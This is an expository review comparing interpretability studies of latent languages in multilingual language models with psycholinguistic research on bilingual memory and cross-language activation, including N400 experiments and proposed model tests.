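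When the output was Japanese, Llama 2's middle layers again favored English. Swallow's middle layers gave noticeable probability to both English and Japanese. LLM-jp's showed almost no English when the model repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences.

French and Chinese were a harder test because neither was a main training language of any of the three models. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured English words when the output was French, and Japanese words when it was Chinese. Zhong and colleagues conclude that LLM-jp has two latent languages and uses the one more closely related to the output language. Swallow did not fit this rule when translating between French and Chinese, since Japanese was more probable when the output was French. The researchers suggest that Swallow's training data may have contained some French–Chinese word pairs, but they could not check this.

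Zhong and colleagues also asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the month in which the Japanese school year starts. The middle layers favoured answers that fitted the culture of the latent language, and later layers moved towards the correct answer, April. This suggests that the latent language can affect more than the choice between two translations. However, there were few questions, and a model trained mostly on American text might favour American facts even if its concepts were not tied to any language.

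Other models also differ in how much English the lens shows. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) compared four models and found Gemma 2 the most centred on English and Aya 23 the least. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) applied the lens to multiple-choice questions and found a bias towards English in the middle layers of Qwen3-32B but none in the older BLOOM-7.1B. BLOOM answered only 16% correctly, compared with 52% for Qwen, so its result may be weak evidence of how a model works when it understands the question.

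Tamo and colleagues also compared hidden states for the same question in English and in another language, averaging over all the tokens in each prompt. The states became much more similar in the early layers, stayed similar through the middle and diverged near the end. As in Liu and colleagues' comparison of reasoning traces, this similarity does not show that English has a special role.

### Does a steady latent language improve the answers?

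A latent language would matter more in practice if models performed worse when it changed. Ozaki, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) expected this in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* and tried to cause such changes. They asked models to translate single words or give facts about countries, and added long passages about Japanese, Chinese or English-speaking culture to the questions, followed by an instruction to act accordingly. The passages filled 20% to 100% of the model's maximum input length.

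The researchers used the logit lens to identify the most probable language in the later half of the layers, and they summarised its consistency in a score. For each of the three languages v, the score is a weighted average:

score(v) = Σ w·D / Σ w

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the lens's predictions change from one layer to the next, and w is the sum of the probabilities of language v at the two layers. The sums include only the steps after which another language is most probable. The model's overall score is the lowest of the three, and a lower score is supposed to mean a more consistent latent language. But the score also depends on how much the predictions change in general, so it doesn't measure language alone.

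If consistency helps, accuracy should fall as the score rises. LLM-jp-3, a later version of LLM-jp, fitted this prediction on factual questions in English with English passages. As the passages grew from 20% to 100% of the maximum length, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.13 and accuracy fell from 22% to 17%, a correlation of −0.97. Gemma 3 showed the opposite correlation, +0.98, on the same kind of prompt. Its accuracy fell from 29% to 12%, but its score stayed at about 0.02.

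Ozaki and colleagues conclude that models do not always need a consistent latent language to perform well. Their correlations are weak support for this, because each uses only five data points and some of the scores barely vary. Passages that fill the whole input may also reduce accuracy just by being long and irrelevant. LLM-jp-3 provides stronger evidence on English questions with Japanese passages. Its most probable latent language was Japanese with the two shorter passages and English with the three longer ones, yet accuracy stayed between 10% and 15% and did not clearly change when the latent language did.

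### Three probes on the same hidden states

All these claims about latent language rely mainly on the logit lens. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) tested whether other probes support them. They studied up to 12 models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and up to 27 languages. The models ranged from GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English, to Apertus, which was the most multilingual by their main measure, accuracy on exam-style questions in many languages.

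They compared the logit lens with the tuned lens, which adjusts each hidden state before applying the model's final step:

h′ = A_j h + b_j

For every layer j, researchers train A_j and b_j so that h′ resembles the model's hidden state after its last layer. This addresses a weakness of the logit lens, since an early layer may arrange information differently from the last one. But Wendler and colleagues had deliberately avoided the tuned lens because it could hide an English phase that existed in the model. If a state in the middle of the model corresponds to "flower" and the final output is "花", training makes the tuned lens convert the first into the second.

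The third probe makes no use of the output vocabulary. Bayazit and colleagues collected hidden states from up to 100 texts per language and, at each layer, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the states of each language. They then calculated how well a new hidden state h fits each distribution:

q(French) = p(h | French) / Σ p(h | language)

The sum runs over all the candidate languages. A state gets a high value for French if it lies where states from French texts usually lie. This geometric probe divides all the probability among the candidate languages, so it can spread the probability widely but can't classify a state as belonging to none of them.

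The researchers first ran a test like Wendler and colleagues', with known words and the logit lens. In translations between languages other than English, Llama 2 again gave English words a relatively high probability. This probability was lower in Aya 23 and lowest in Apertus.

They then used ordinary text, where no single next word is correct. To apply the two lenses, they generated short continuations from the intermediate layers and used a separate program to identify their language. The logit lens gave English even more probability than in the test with known words. The tuned lens and the geometric probe favoured the language of the prompt.

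The two probes' results differed most in moderately multilingual models. Between halfway and three quarters of the way through Llama 3.1's layers, the logit lens still found a lot of English, but the geometric probe already favoured the prompt's language. The results for Apertus were closer, since both probes found little English in the late layers. Even there, the geometric probe sometimes gave its highest probability to a language that was neither English nor the language of the prompt.

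The geometric probe also showed changes at much earlier layers than the lenses did. In Llama 2 and Aya 23, the probe's confidence in any one language dropped sharply near the start and recovered from the middle layers on. Bayazit and colleagues interpret the drop as a mixing of languages. In Apertus, confidence stayed low until late in the model. In OLMo 2, which was trained mainly on English, the languages stayed in separate regions through almost all the layers, so even the early mixing does not occur in every model.

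These readings need not contradict one another. A single hidden state could lie among the states from Turkish texts because it encodes the prompt's language, and also be closer to the English word "flower" than to the Turkish "çiçek". Each probe's design also favours a certain kind of answer. Researchers fit the geometric probe to states from texts in known languages, which makes it sensitive to the input language. They train the tuned lens to match the final state, which moves its readings towards the output. The logit lens has no such training, but a slight lean towards English can dominate its probabilities.

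Some of the differences seem to come from the models and not only from the probes. The readings differed greatly between models but changed little when the questions were about the arts instead of science. Bayazit and colleagues had expected further training to follow instructions to move the readings towards English, because such training often uses less multilingual data, but it did not move them much in that direction.

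OLMo 2 and Apertus are unusual because their developers released copies saved at different stages of training. The researchers compared ten copies of each, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. In OLMo 2, the geometric probe gave confident language readings from the first copy on, while readings of the decoded continuations became more confident over roughly the first 20% to 30% of training. Confident readings of a language other than the prompt's were rare with the geometric probe but moderately common in the decoded text, where they slowly increased. In Apertus, the results of both probes changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of training. The two probes seldom indicated the same language at any stage in either model, so their disagreement was not a temporary effect of incomplete training.

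The study can't determine which probe is right, because nobody has an independent record of a model's latent language to check the probes' results against. It also includes no interventions, so it can't show which patterns affect the output. Its models are small by current standards, and the geometric probe is only one of several ways to infer language from the positions of hidden states.

### The same bilinguals, with shared and separate memories

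Psychologists also disputed whether bilingual people store what they learn in one code or two. Durgunoǧlu and Roediger (1987), in *Test differences in accessing bilingual memory*, found evidence for both in the same experiment. Their Spanish–English bilinguals studied material under the same conditions, and only the later memory test differed.

One test was free recall, in which people produce as many of the studied items as they can, in any order. The results were generally independent of language, as one would expect from a single store. Another test was word-fragment completion, in which people fill in the missing letters of a word such as "f_ow_r". They usually succeed more often if they have recently read the word. This benefit was specific to the language of study, which would suggest two stores. In the third test, people judged whether an item had appeared before, and the results showed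 some of each pattern.

Durgunoǧlu and Roediger explained the results by the processes that each test requires. Recalling a list relies largely on the meanings of the words, and "flor" and "flower" mean much the same. Completing a fragment relies on the letters, so having read "flor" is little help with "f_ow_r". Their general principle, called transfer-appropriate processing, is that people do better on a memory test when it requires the same mental operations as the original learning.

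Roediger (1990), a review of memory research in *American Psychologist*, describes similar reversals that do not involve a second language. In an experiment by Smith and Branscombe, people either read words such as "religious" or produced them from clues to their meaning. They later recalled 61% of the words they had produced and 45% of those they had read. When they were given word fragments to complete, they did better on the words they had read, completing 62% of these and 43% of those they had produced. They completed 41% of words they had not studied, so producing a word from its meaning had hardly helped them complete its fragment.

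Separate memory systems in the brain could also explain these results, because people deliberately try to remember words in free recall but not in fragment completion. Teresa Blaxton designed an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations by adding two tests to the usual ones. In the first, people deliberately tried to remember words from the list, but the cues depended on form, such as "treasure" for the similar-looking word "treason". The second depended on meaning, but people did not have to try to remember the list. They answered general-knowledge questions, such as what crime the Rosenbergs were executed for.

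The systems explanation predicted that the two deliberate tests would show the same pattern, and the processing explanation predicted that the two tests of meaning would. The results matched the processing explanation. Reading a word helped more than producing it from a clue on both tests of form, and producing it helped more on both tests of meaning. Roediger points out that earlier experiments could not have distinguished between the explanations, because their deliberate tests had nearly always depended on meaning and their other tests on form.

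Durgunoǧlu and Roediger judged that the old question of whether bilinguals have one code or two seemed impossible to decide, because changing the test could reverse the answer. They proposed asking instead which processes a test shares with the original learning. Researchers continued to study how bilinguals represent words, but those who made claims about shared memory now had to specify the task. By 1992, de Groot and Barry were adding that researchers should also specify the words.

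### Predicting where probes will disagree

The claim that "Llama 2 has English as its latent language" is incomplete in the same way as "bilinguals have one memory", because neither specifies the test. More exactly, when the largest Llama 2 model translates into Chinese, the logit lens gives the English version of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese one in layers 41 to 70. This is well supported, but it doesn't establish where the geometric probe would place the same states, or whether the tuned lens would show English at all.

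Blaxton's experiment also suggests a way to investigate why the tests disagree. Bayazit and colleagues' main comparison of the geometric probe and the lenses used prompts in a single language, so the input and the expected output were usually in the same language. Translation prompts would separate the two. Suppose researchers start by asking the model to translate French "fleur" into Chinese. If the geometric probe mainly detects the input, its result should change when they replace "fleur" with German "Blume" and keep Chinese as the output language. If the tuned lens mainly predicts the output, its result should change when they keep "fleur" and ask for Russian. If the logit lens detects a concept that leans towards English, it should favour "flower" for all three prompts. If one of these predictions failed, that would be evidence against the explanation behind it.

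The comparison with memory tests has an important limit. A person does the recalling and the fragment completion, so even when the two tests disagree, each result shows a way that the person can use their memory. A probe, however, is a calculation that researchers perform on a copy of the hidden state. Llama 2 does not apply its final step at layer 50 in normal use, and it never compares its states with distributions fitted to 100 texts. When two probes disagree, one of them may therefore have measured something that no later layer uses. Researchers can find out only by changing that part of the hidden state and checking whether the output changes too.

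## Chinese behind English reading: is the hidden language in use, or a trace of learning?

If a probe finds English in a model's hidden states, later layers may be using it, or it may only be a trace of training. Psychologists have debated the same two possibilities for Chinese in the minds of bilingual people reading English. The debate began with an experiment in which Chinese students saw only English words, yet their brain responses depended on how those words translate into Chinese.

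### A repeated syllable that nobody noticed

Guillaume Thierry and Yan Jing Wu published the experiment in 2007, and Wu's *The Nature of Cross-Language Activation in Late Chinese-English Bilinguals* (2008) describes it more fully. Participants read two English words, one after the other, and pressed a key to show whether the meanings were related. The English words "train" and "ham" are unrelated in meaning, spelling and sound. In Mandarin, however, a train is *huo che* and ham is *huo tui*, so both words begin with the same character and syllable. If readers call up the Chinese words, "train" should prime "ham".

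The 200 word pairs were of four types:

| | Related in meaning | Unrelated in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese character repeated | post – mail (*you zheng – you jian*) | train – ham (*huo che – huo tui*) |
| No character repeated | love – rose (*ai qing – mei gui*) | apple – table (*ping guo – zhuo zi*) |

The study tested 15 Chinese–English bilinguals who had started English at school at about 12 or 13 and had lived in the UK for 18 months on average. Fifteen English speakers who knew no Chinese read the same words, so any effect in this group would have to come from the English words themselves. Another 15 people, newly arrived from China with very little English, read the Chinese translations, so their results showed the effect of the repetition when readers could see it.

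In all three groups, the second word produced a smaller N400 when it was related in meaning to the first. The bilinguals also had a smaller N400 when the Chinese translations shared a character, whether or not the English words were related. The Chinese readers showed this effect too, but the English speakers did not. Wu found the same pattern when participants heard the words instead of reading them.

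The bilinguals pressed the keys faster for related pairs, but the hidden repetition had no detectable effect on their speed and no reliable effect on their errors. When Wu asked them afterwards, none had noticed it. From reaction times alone, researchers would have concluded that Chinese played no part.

The English speakers were a useful control. The English words in the repeated-character pairs happened to be longer on average, and both groups that read English showed a small difference between the conditions within 90 milliseconds of seeing a word. The English speakers didn't show the later N400 effect, which suggests that word length caused only the early difference. In the spoken version, the early difference disappeared and the bilinguals' N400 effect remained.

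The timing of the effect suggests when Chinese became available, if it did. In people reading Chinese, the repeated character also reduced an earlier wave, between 150 and 200 milliseconds. The bilinguals showed no effect of the repetition until the N400, about when the meaning of the English words began to affect their brain response. Wu infers that they reached the Chinese words while or after understanding the English ones. That would not fit Weinreich's subordinate arrangement, in which a reader needs the Chinese word to reach the meaning.

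### Why every word was in English

Wu kept Chinese out of the experiment because its presence could have produced the effect. According to the psycholinguist François Grosjean, the situation affects how active each of a bilingual person's languages is, a state he calls language mode. In a monolingual mode, one language is highly active and the other much less so, while in a bilingual mode both are active. An experiment that shows words from two languages, or words that exist in both, may put people into a bilingual mode. Wu cites a picture-naming study that switched between German and Spanish, in which most participants said that the word from the wrong language "popped up" in their mind.

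An all-English session reduces this problem but may not remove it. The participants knew they were in a psychology experiment, and some may have guessed that they were invited because they spoke Chinese.

Researchers who study models have often used the kind of prompt that Wu avoided. Wendler and colleagues' French–Chinese translation prompts name both languages, mix them and require the model to translate between them. The prompts contain no English, so the model can't be copying its English from them. But the model probably learned to translate largely from texts paired with English, so a translation request might activate English in a way that an ordinary French sentence does not.

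The closest equivalent of Wu's design is to have the model continue a plain French text in French, with no English instructions or language names in the prompt. Bayazit and colleagues used ordinary text in one language and still found English in the middle layers of several models with the logit lens. Translation prompts are therefore not the only cause of such readings, though they may affect their strength. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same French sentence alone and after a few lines of French–Chinese translation, then comparing the English probabilities at each layer.

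This comparison would be cleaner in a model than in a person, because a model's hidden states depend only on its parameters and input text, while a participant is still affected by conversations from earlier that day. Researchers do have to check all of the input, since chat systems often add English instructions that the user never sees.

### Sound, not spelling

The words *huo che* and *huo tui* share both a written character and a syllable. Wu's second study separated the two by using some pairs whose translations shared only a sound and others whose translations shared only a character. For example, "accountant" and "conference" are *kuai ji* and *hui yi*, in which the character 会 is pronounced differently. The bilinguals' N400 was smaller when the sound repeated but not when only the character did. Wu and Thierry reported the same result in a 2010 paper whose title describes bilinguals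 as hearing Chinese while they read English.

Mandarin syllables also have tones, so the same consonants and vowels can mean "chicken" in one tone and "squeeze" in another. In *Electrophysiological dynamics of Chinese phonology during visual word recognition in Chinese-English bilinguals*, Wen, Filik and van Heuven (2018) varied the syllable and the tone separately. For example, "mirror" and "police" translate as *jingzi* and *jingcha*, which start with the same syllable in different tones. A shared syllable reduced the bilinguals' N400 even when the tones differed, but a shared tone alone had no effect.

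This time the key presses also showed an effect, with participants responding 14 milliseconds faster when the hidden syllable repeated. Wen and colleagues suggest that they detected it because they used more trials, 120 with a repeated syllable compared with 45 in Wu and Thierry's 2010 study. Noise may therefore explain why earlier studies found no effect on speed.

One of their results complicates the comparison between the groups. When bilinguals read the Chinese translations themselves, a repeated syllable increased a positive wave that follows the N400, but did not reduce the N400 itself. Wu had argued that hidden and visible repetition have the same mechanism because their effects look alike, but here the effects differed.

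### The objection: the links may be in the English words

The psychologist Albert Costa and his co-authors accepted the brain results but not the conclusion that bilinguals activate Chinese when they read English. They proposed that Chinese had shaped the links between English words while the participants were learning them (Costa, Pannunzi and colleagues, 2016, *Do bilinguals automatically activate their native language*).

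Suppose a Chinese speaker who already knows "ham" is learning "train". The new word activates its translation, *huo che*. This activates *huo tui*, which shares a sound with it, and *huo tui* activates "ham", so "train" and "ham" are briefly active together. Things that are repeatedly active at the same time tend to become linked (Hebbian learning), so the learner gradually forms a direct link between the two English words. Years later, a fluent reader may no longer activate any Chinese while reading English, but the link remains and reduces the N400. English monolinguals never formed the link, so they show no effect.

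Costa and colleagues compare this to learning to read. Listeners have more trouble recognising "beak" than "luck", apparently because the ending of "beak" could be spelled in several ways. Listeners may call up spellings whenever they hear speech, or learning to spell may have permanently changed how their minds store the sounds of words, with no spelling involved while they listen.

The same explanation can cover the later findings. If learning works mainly through sound, the inherited links will follow the sounds of Chinese words and not their characters. The explanation also extends to an experiment by Marian and Spivey, in which Russian–English bilinguals heard an English instruction to pick up a shark and tended to look at a balloon, which is *sharik* in Russian. Hearing "shark" may have activated *sharik*, or the English words "shark" and "balloon" may have become linked years earlier.

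To show that the idea could work, Costa and colleagues built a simulation of six words: "train", "ham", "apple" and their Chinese translations. At first the only link was between *huo che* and *huo tui*. At each step, the simulation received one English word with an input of 40, together with its translation at 15 and the other four words at 4, all with some random variation. Activity spread along the links, and the links then grew according to this rule:

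new w = w + r · S(a) · (1 − w) · 2 / (1 + e^(n/6000))

Here w is the strength of the link from one word to another, r is a small random number, and S(a) rises from 0 to 1 with the activity a of the first word. The factor (1 − w) stops a link from growing beyond 1. The last factor slows learning by shrinking as the number of steps, n, increases, and after 30,000 steps it is about 0.013. A link grows only if the word it leads to has an activity above 20.

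After training, "train" activated "ham" more than "apple". Costa and colleagues then removed what they described as the influence of Chinese and tested the English words again, and the difference was almost unchanged. They presented this as proof that the explanation is possible, not as evidence that bilinguals stop activating their first language.

### Cutting the links in both directions

Costa's team shared their code with Thierry's group. The group's reply, *Found in translation* (Oppenheim, Wu and Thierry, 2018), showed that the test had left most of the Chinese influence in place. Costa's team had cut only the links from English words to Chinese ones. During the test, *huo che* still received its input of 15 whenever "train" appeared, and it could still pass activity to "ham".

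The links that they did cut had never developed. With an input of only 15, the Chinese words stayed below the activity level that the learning rule required, so no link towards them could grow. The simulation with Chinese "removed" was therefore the same as the one with Chinese intact, and gave the same result.

Oppenheim and colleagues repeated the test with the links cut in both directions. They also left out the special input to the translation, which can't affect the English words once the links are gone. They measured the advantage of "ham" over "apple" with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It fell from 0.37 in the original test to 0.046. If activity varies roughly normally, "ham" would be more active than "apple" in about 60% of random comparisons in the original test and about 51% with the links cut.

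This is a serious failure of the demonstration, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. The small remaining difference comes from a direct link between "train" and "ham", so the mechanism exists in the simulation. The size of the difference depends on settings that nobody has measured in people, such as the amount of noise and the speed of learning. A version with thousands of words and different settings might produce a larger difference or none.

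Oppenheim and colleagues also make objections that apply beyond this simulation. Its links can only become stronger, whereas in most theories of learning, useless links also weaken. A link between "train" and "ham" is of no use to someone reading English, so a learner who meets sentences about ham and cheese should strengthen the link between those two words and gradually lose the accidental one between "train" and "ham". Yet in the 2007 experiment, the hidden repetition had about half the effect of meaning, roughly 1 microvolt compared with 2, which is surprisingly large for a leftover with no function.

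Costa and colleagues conceded that the links might fade unless Chinese kept refreshing them. Oppenheim and colleagues reply that if the links survive only because Chinese words keep becoming active, then Chinese can't normally be disconnected in these readers.

### Later evidence

In *Can learning explain cognate effects in bilingual comprehension and production?*, Martin Pickering, one of Costa's co-authors, returns to the dispute with Winther and Matusevych. They reject the claim that inherited links must be weaker than links from ordinary use, since inheritance and use could both create strong ones. They also treat the simulation as only one version of the learning account. In another version, fluent bilinguals still activate both languages, but only in situations that involve both. In a third, the first language always becomes active, but too weakly or too late to explain the N400 effect.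 They don't offer a new simulation that keeps a large effect after a complete cut.

In *Testing for Nonselective Bilingual Lexical Access Using L1 Attrited Bilinguals*, Pu, Medina and colleagues (2019) tested a prediction on which the two accounts differ. Their participants were 25 Spanish–English bilinguals in San Diego who were fluent in English but had lost different amounts of their Spanish. They judged pairs such as "egg" and "bone", which are *huevo* and *hueso* in Spanish. The participants' present command of Spanish should matter if Spanish becomes active as they read, but not if the effect comes from links formed when they learned English.

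Because the N400 results varied with the loss of Spanish, Pu and colleagues conclude that the learning account is wrong. But Costa and colleagues had themselves predicted weaker effects in people who stop using their first language, because the links would no longer be refreshed. In addition, the questionnaire used to measure loss covered the age at which people learned English, so those who had lost more Spanish may have started English younger and relied less on Spanish translations while learning it. They would then have formed fewer links between words like "egg" and "bone".

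The effect has also appeared in the other direction, with English behind Chinese reading. Yang, Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Bilingual Brains Learn to Use L2 Alliterations Covertly like Poets*, had Chinese students judge pairs of Chinese words whose English translations sometimes began with the same sound, such as "doctor" and "dollar". The shared English sound changed the N400 in 24 students with advanced English, especially for unrelated pairs. The pattern differed in 24 students with ordinary English, and reaction times showed no effect. If this is a trace of learning, a language learned after the age of ten must have created new links between Chinese words the students had known since childhood. Costa and colleagues had allowed for that possibility, though they knew of no evidence for it at the time.

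The effect has limits. In 2011, Zhang, van Heuven and Conklin reported that a hidden Chinese character could speed up responses even when the first English word was masked. In *Limitations of translation activation in masked priming*, Wen and van Heuven ran three experiments with 118 Chinese–English bilinguals in total, including an exact repetition of the 2011 study, and found no such effect. A masked Chinese word did speed up responses to an English word whose translation shared a character with it. They concluded that a masked English word doesn't activate its Chinese translation, though a visible English word does.

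The absence of priming is a problem for both accounts, but perhaps more so for the learning account. If English words are directly linked, a masked word would not need time to activate its translation before it could prime another. But masked words often have weak effects, so the absence of priming is only slight evidence.

On balance, activation of the first language during reading remains the simpler explanation, because it explains the N400 results in both directions without assuming that useless links last for years. But none of the experiments rules out a contribution from learning. Researchers can't cut the connection between a reader's Chinese and English and test the reader again, so they have to compare people who also differ in many other ways.

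### English as a step or as a shape

Costa's question applies to the English that the logit lens finds when a model writes French. To produce "fleur", later layers may depend on the word "flower", or only on a concept that happens to be closer to English, as Wendler and colleagues proposed. The lens would give "flower" a high probability either way.

The distinction between "in use" and "a trace of learning" applies differently to people and models. A bilingual person learned their languages years before the experiment, so the two phrases describe events at different times. A model computes its hidden states afresh for every text, using parameters that training has fixed, so any lean towards English is in that sense a trace of training. Researchers still need to determine whether the output depends on that lean.

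In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar used both observation and intervention. They first applied the logit lens to open-ended sentences rather than single-word translations. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat gliding over the water, the lens showed English words for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun) before the French words appeared. English equivalents did not appear before grammatical words such as "du" and "le".

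To see how general this was, they had four models generate 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared at an earlier layer. It often did for nouns and verbs, but in Llama 3.1 and Aya 23 it seldom did for prepositions, articles and conjunctions. In Mandarin output, the English equivalent appeared earlier for 71% of all words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23.

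The difference between kinds of word is evidence against the simplest form of the translation idea, in which a model composes an English sentence and then converts it, because a complete English sentence would also have articles and prepositions. But the method may explain part of the difference. French "du" corresponds to "of the" in some sentences and to nothing in others, so its English equivalent is harder to find than that of "lac". Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch and English, cause the opposite error, because the Dutch word can be counted as English.

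The four models also serve as a rough comparison group, and Aya 23's low figure is consistent with its training on the widest range of languages. But the models differ in size and design as well as in languages. Wu's English monolinguals were a better control, because they were predicted to show no effect. An equivalent control would be a model that writes good French but was trained on almost no English. If the test detected English in that model too, the test would be faulty.

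### Steering a model with English

The intervention used steering vectors. Researchers calculate the difference between a model's hidden states for two contrasting inputs and add it to the hidden state during another run:

v = h("love") − h("hate")

new h = h + γv

The number γ sets how strongly v is applied. If the model then writes more about love, its later layers can use the information in v. Schut and colleagues made such vectors for 72 target words, such as "animal", from sentences in English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They added these vectors while a model completed an open-ended sentence, along with a second vector that steered it towards the desired language. An attempt succeeded if the sentence contained the target word and the text remained coherent.

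The English vectors generally worked best, even when both the prompt and the output were in another language. Adding a vector from English sentences was more effective at making a model write about animals in French than adding one from French sentences. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from all languages would work about equally well if the models used a universal space of concepts, and conclude that the models select these words in English.

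This result is stronger evidence than a logit lens reading, because the output changed. It shows that the later layers can turn an English-derived state into French text, but not that the model passes through such a state when nobody adds one.

There is also another explanation for the advantage of English. Each vector can be thought of as a concept plus an error:

v(English) = c + e(English)

v(French) = c + e(French)

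The concept c may be the same in both. If the model has learned English better, its English sentences may give a more accurate estimate of c, and the English vector would then work better in every language. Schut and colleagues found that vectors for the same concept were fairly similar across languages, which fits this explanation. They also found a part specific to each language, but did not show that the English-specific part caused the advantage.

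Averaging the vectors for "animal" from the four other languages could help separate the explanations, because it reduces errors that differ between languages. If the average steered French as well as the English vector did, the English advantage would probably come from a cleaner estimate. If English still worked much better, the English-specific part would be more likely to matter.

In another experiment, Schut and colleagues mixed hidden states for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in Dutch and in English. The models answered correctly about as often from these mixtures as from the original states, which suggests that the fact and the language are at least partly separable. The models tended to answer in English, which could mean that their concepts are biased towards English, or only that their choice of output language is.

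A more direct test would be to remove only the part of each hidden state that distinguishes English from the other languages while the model writes French. Researchers would then compare the damage with the effect of removing an equally large German part. If removing the English part impaired French nouns much more, this would show that the model depends on it. Oppenheim and colleagues' reply to Costa suggests also checking that the English part stays removed, because later layers may rebuild it from what remains. The output would then be normal even though the model still relied on English.

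### A hidden-overlap test for a model

The design with "train" and "ham" could also be adapted for a model. The French words "printemps" (the season) and "ressort" (a metal coil) have unrelated meanings and different forms, but both translate into English as "spring". If a model activates the English word while it processes French, "printemps" should make "ressort" more probable. In related research on people, Norman, Eviatar and Degani (2024) discuss what they call the shared-translation effect as critical evidence that bilinguals activate translations.

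Such pairs are especially useful because the two meanings of "spring", a season and a coil, have no concept in common. A connection between them is therefore more likely to come from the English word form. With "fleur" and "flower", it is hard to tell whether a connection comes from the English word or from a concept that both languages share.

The test needs control pairs in which each French word appears once with an overlap and once without. A second English word with two meanings makes this possible. "Phoque" (the animal) and "sceau" (a wax stamp) both translate as "seal". Every prompt could use the same French frame, such as a sentence that gives a first word and then a second, and researchers would measure the surprisal S of the second word:

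effect = S(sceau | printemps) + S(ressort | phoque) − S(ressort | printemps) − S(sceau | phoque)

The first two terms come from mismatched pairs and the last two from pairs with a shared translation. Since the same four words appear on both sides, differences in how common they are cancel out. A positive result would mean that the shared English word helps. A result of 1 bit would mean that the combined probability of the matched pairs is twice that of the mismatched ones. Researchers would need many such sets, because one accidental association in French could produce an effect of that size. They would also need some openly related pairs, such as "printemps" and "été" (summer), to show that the measure can detect priming.

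A model trained mainly on French, with very little English, would play the role of Wu's English monolinguals. It should show the effect for "printemps" and "été" but not for "printemps" and "ressort". A model trained mainly on German and French would be even more informative. The German word "Feder" means both a feather and a metal spring, so in that model "ressort" should become more probable after "plume" (feather) but not after "printemps". An English-heavy model should show the reverse. A general difference in quality between the two models could not easily produce these opposite results.

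Even a clear effect would not rule out Costa's alternative. Models learn from bilingual dictionaries and word lists, where "printemps" and "ressort" may appear together in the entry for "spring". A model could learn to associate the two French words directly from such pages, and later read French without using English. If the training text is public, researchers can search it for the pairs and exclude those that often occur together.

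Both meanings of "spring" also share one output token. To write English well, a model has to give that token a high score in sentences about seasons and in sentences about mattresses. The token has only one output vector, u, so hidden states for both concepts have to point partly in its direction. Hidden states for the French words may have come to do the same as a result. In that case, the logit lens would show "spring" for both "printemps" and "ressort", and their hidden states would be slightly similar, even if the model never retrieved an English word, so neither observation could replace the measurement of surprisal.

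Researchers could then test whether the priming depends on this shared direction by removing it from the hidden states for "printemps":

new h = h − ((u·h) / (u·u)) u

They would repeat the removal at every later layer so that the model could not restore the direction. As a control, they would remove the direction of "seal" instead, which should reduce the priming between "phoque" and "sceau" but not between "printemps" and "ressort". If removing the direction of "spring" eliminated the priming from "printemps" to "ressort", the model would be using something tied to the English word, even if training had put it there. If the priming survived, the model would more probably have a direct link between the two French words, like the one Costa and colleagues proposed for "train" and "ham".

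## Does the second language reach meaning through the first?

When someone reads in their second language, words from their first can become active without helping them understand what they read. Wu's bilinguals, for example, seemed to activate the Chinese words only while or after they understood the English ones. Beginners, however, often say that a foreign word makes sense only once they remember its translation. A Dutch speaker learning English could get from "bike" to the idea of a bicycle either directly or through the Dutch word "fiets".

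These routes resemble Weinreich's compound and subordinate arrangements, but psychologists turned them into models with testable predictions. The textbook chapter *Bilingual Language Processing* describes both. In the word association model, an L2 word must activate its L1 translation to reach its meaning. In the concept mediation model, the words of both languages connect to shared concepts but not directly to each other.

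### Naming pictures and translating words

Potter, So and colleagues (1984), in *Lexical and conceptual representation in beginning and proficient bilinguals*, compared two tasks for which the models predict different times. In one, participants translated an L1 word into their L2. In the other, they named a picture in their L2. For a Dutch speaker, the steps would be:

| | Translating "fiets" into English | Naming a picture of a bicycle in English |
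|---|---|---|
| Word association | "fiets" → "bike" | picture → concept → "fiets" → "bike" |
| Concept mediation | "fiets" → concept → "bike" | picture → concept → "bike" |

If the word association model is right, naming the picture should take clearly longer than translating, because the speaker has to find the concept and the Dutch word before translating that word. If the concept mediation model is right, the two tasks should take about the same time.

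Fluent Chinese–English bilinguals took about as long to translate words as to name pictures, as the concept mediation model predicts. More surprisingly, so did American students whose French was still weak, but they had already had French lessons at school. In 1988, Kroll and Curley tested learners at an earlier stage and found that they translated faster than they named pictures. Perhaps people start by going through their first language and learn to connect the second directly to meaning as they improve.

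Both tasks end with the speaker producing an L2 word, so they provide little evidence about how people understand one. Kroll and Tokowicz (2005), in *Models of Bilingual Representation and Processing*, criticise early research for treating comprehension and production as if they were the same. Readers go from word to concept and speakers from concept to word, and a learner may take the direct route for one but not the other.

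### Grouped lists and the Revised Hierarchical Model

In 1994, Kroll and Stewart had fluent Dutch–English bilinguals translate lists of words in both directions. The lists were either in random order or grouped by category, with all the fruits together, for example. Someone who has just translated "apple" and "pear" has several fruit concepts active when "plum" appears, and the names of those fruits compete with the right answer. Grouping should therefore slow people down if they translate through concepts, but make no difference if they go straight from one word to the other.

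Grouping slowed translation from Dutch into English but had no reliable effect on translation from English into Dutch. The participants were also faster when translating into Dutch. Kroll and Stewart concluded that the two directions use different routes, and proposed the Revised Hierarchical Model, which combines the two older models by giving their links different strengths:

| Link | Strength |
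|---|---|
| L1 word → concept | strong |
| L2 word → concept | weak at first, stronger with proficiency |
| L2 word → L1 word | strong |
| L1 word → L2 word | weak |

In the model, these strengths come from the order in which a person learns the two languages. A Dutch child links "fiets" to bicycles years before learning the English word "bike". At school, she learns "bike" as another word for "fiets", which creates a strong link from the English word to the Dutch one. The link from "fiets" to "bike" stays weak because she has little reason to practise it until she starts speaking English. As she uses English more, "bike" gradually gains a direct link to the concept.

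The model does not fully fit the experiment that inspired it. Kroll and Stewart's participants were fluent in English, so according to the model they should have had strong direct links from English words to concepts. Yet they seemed to translate from English into Dutch without using concepts.

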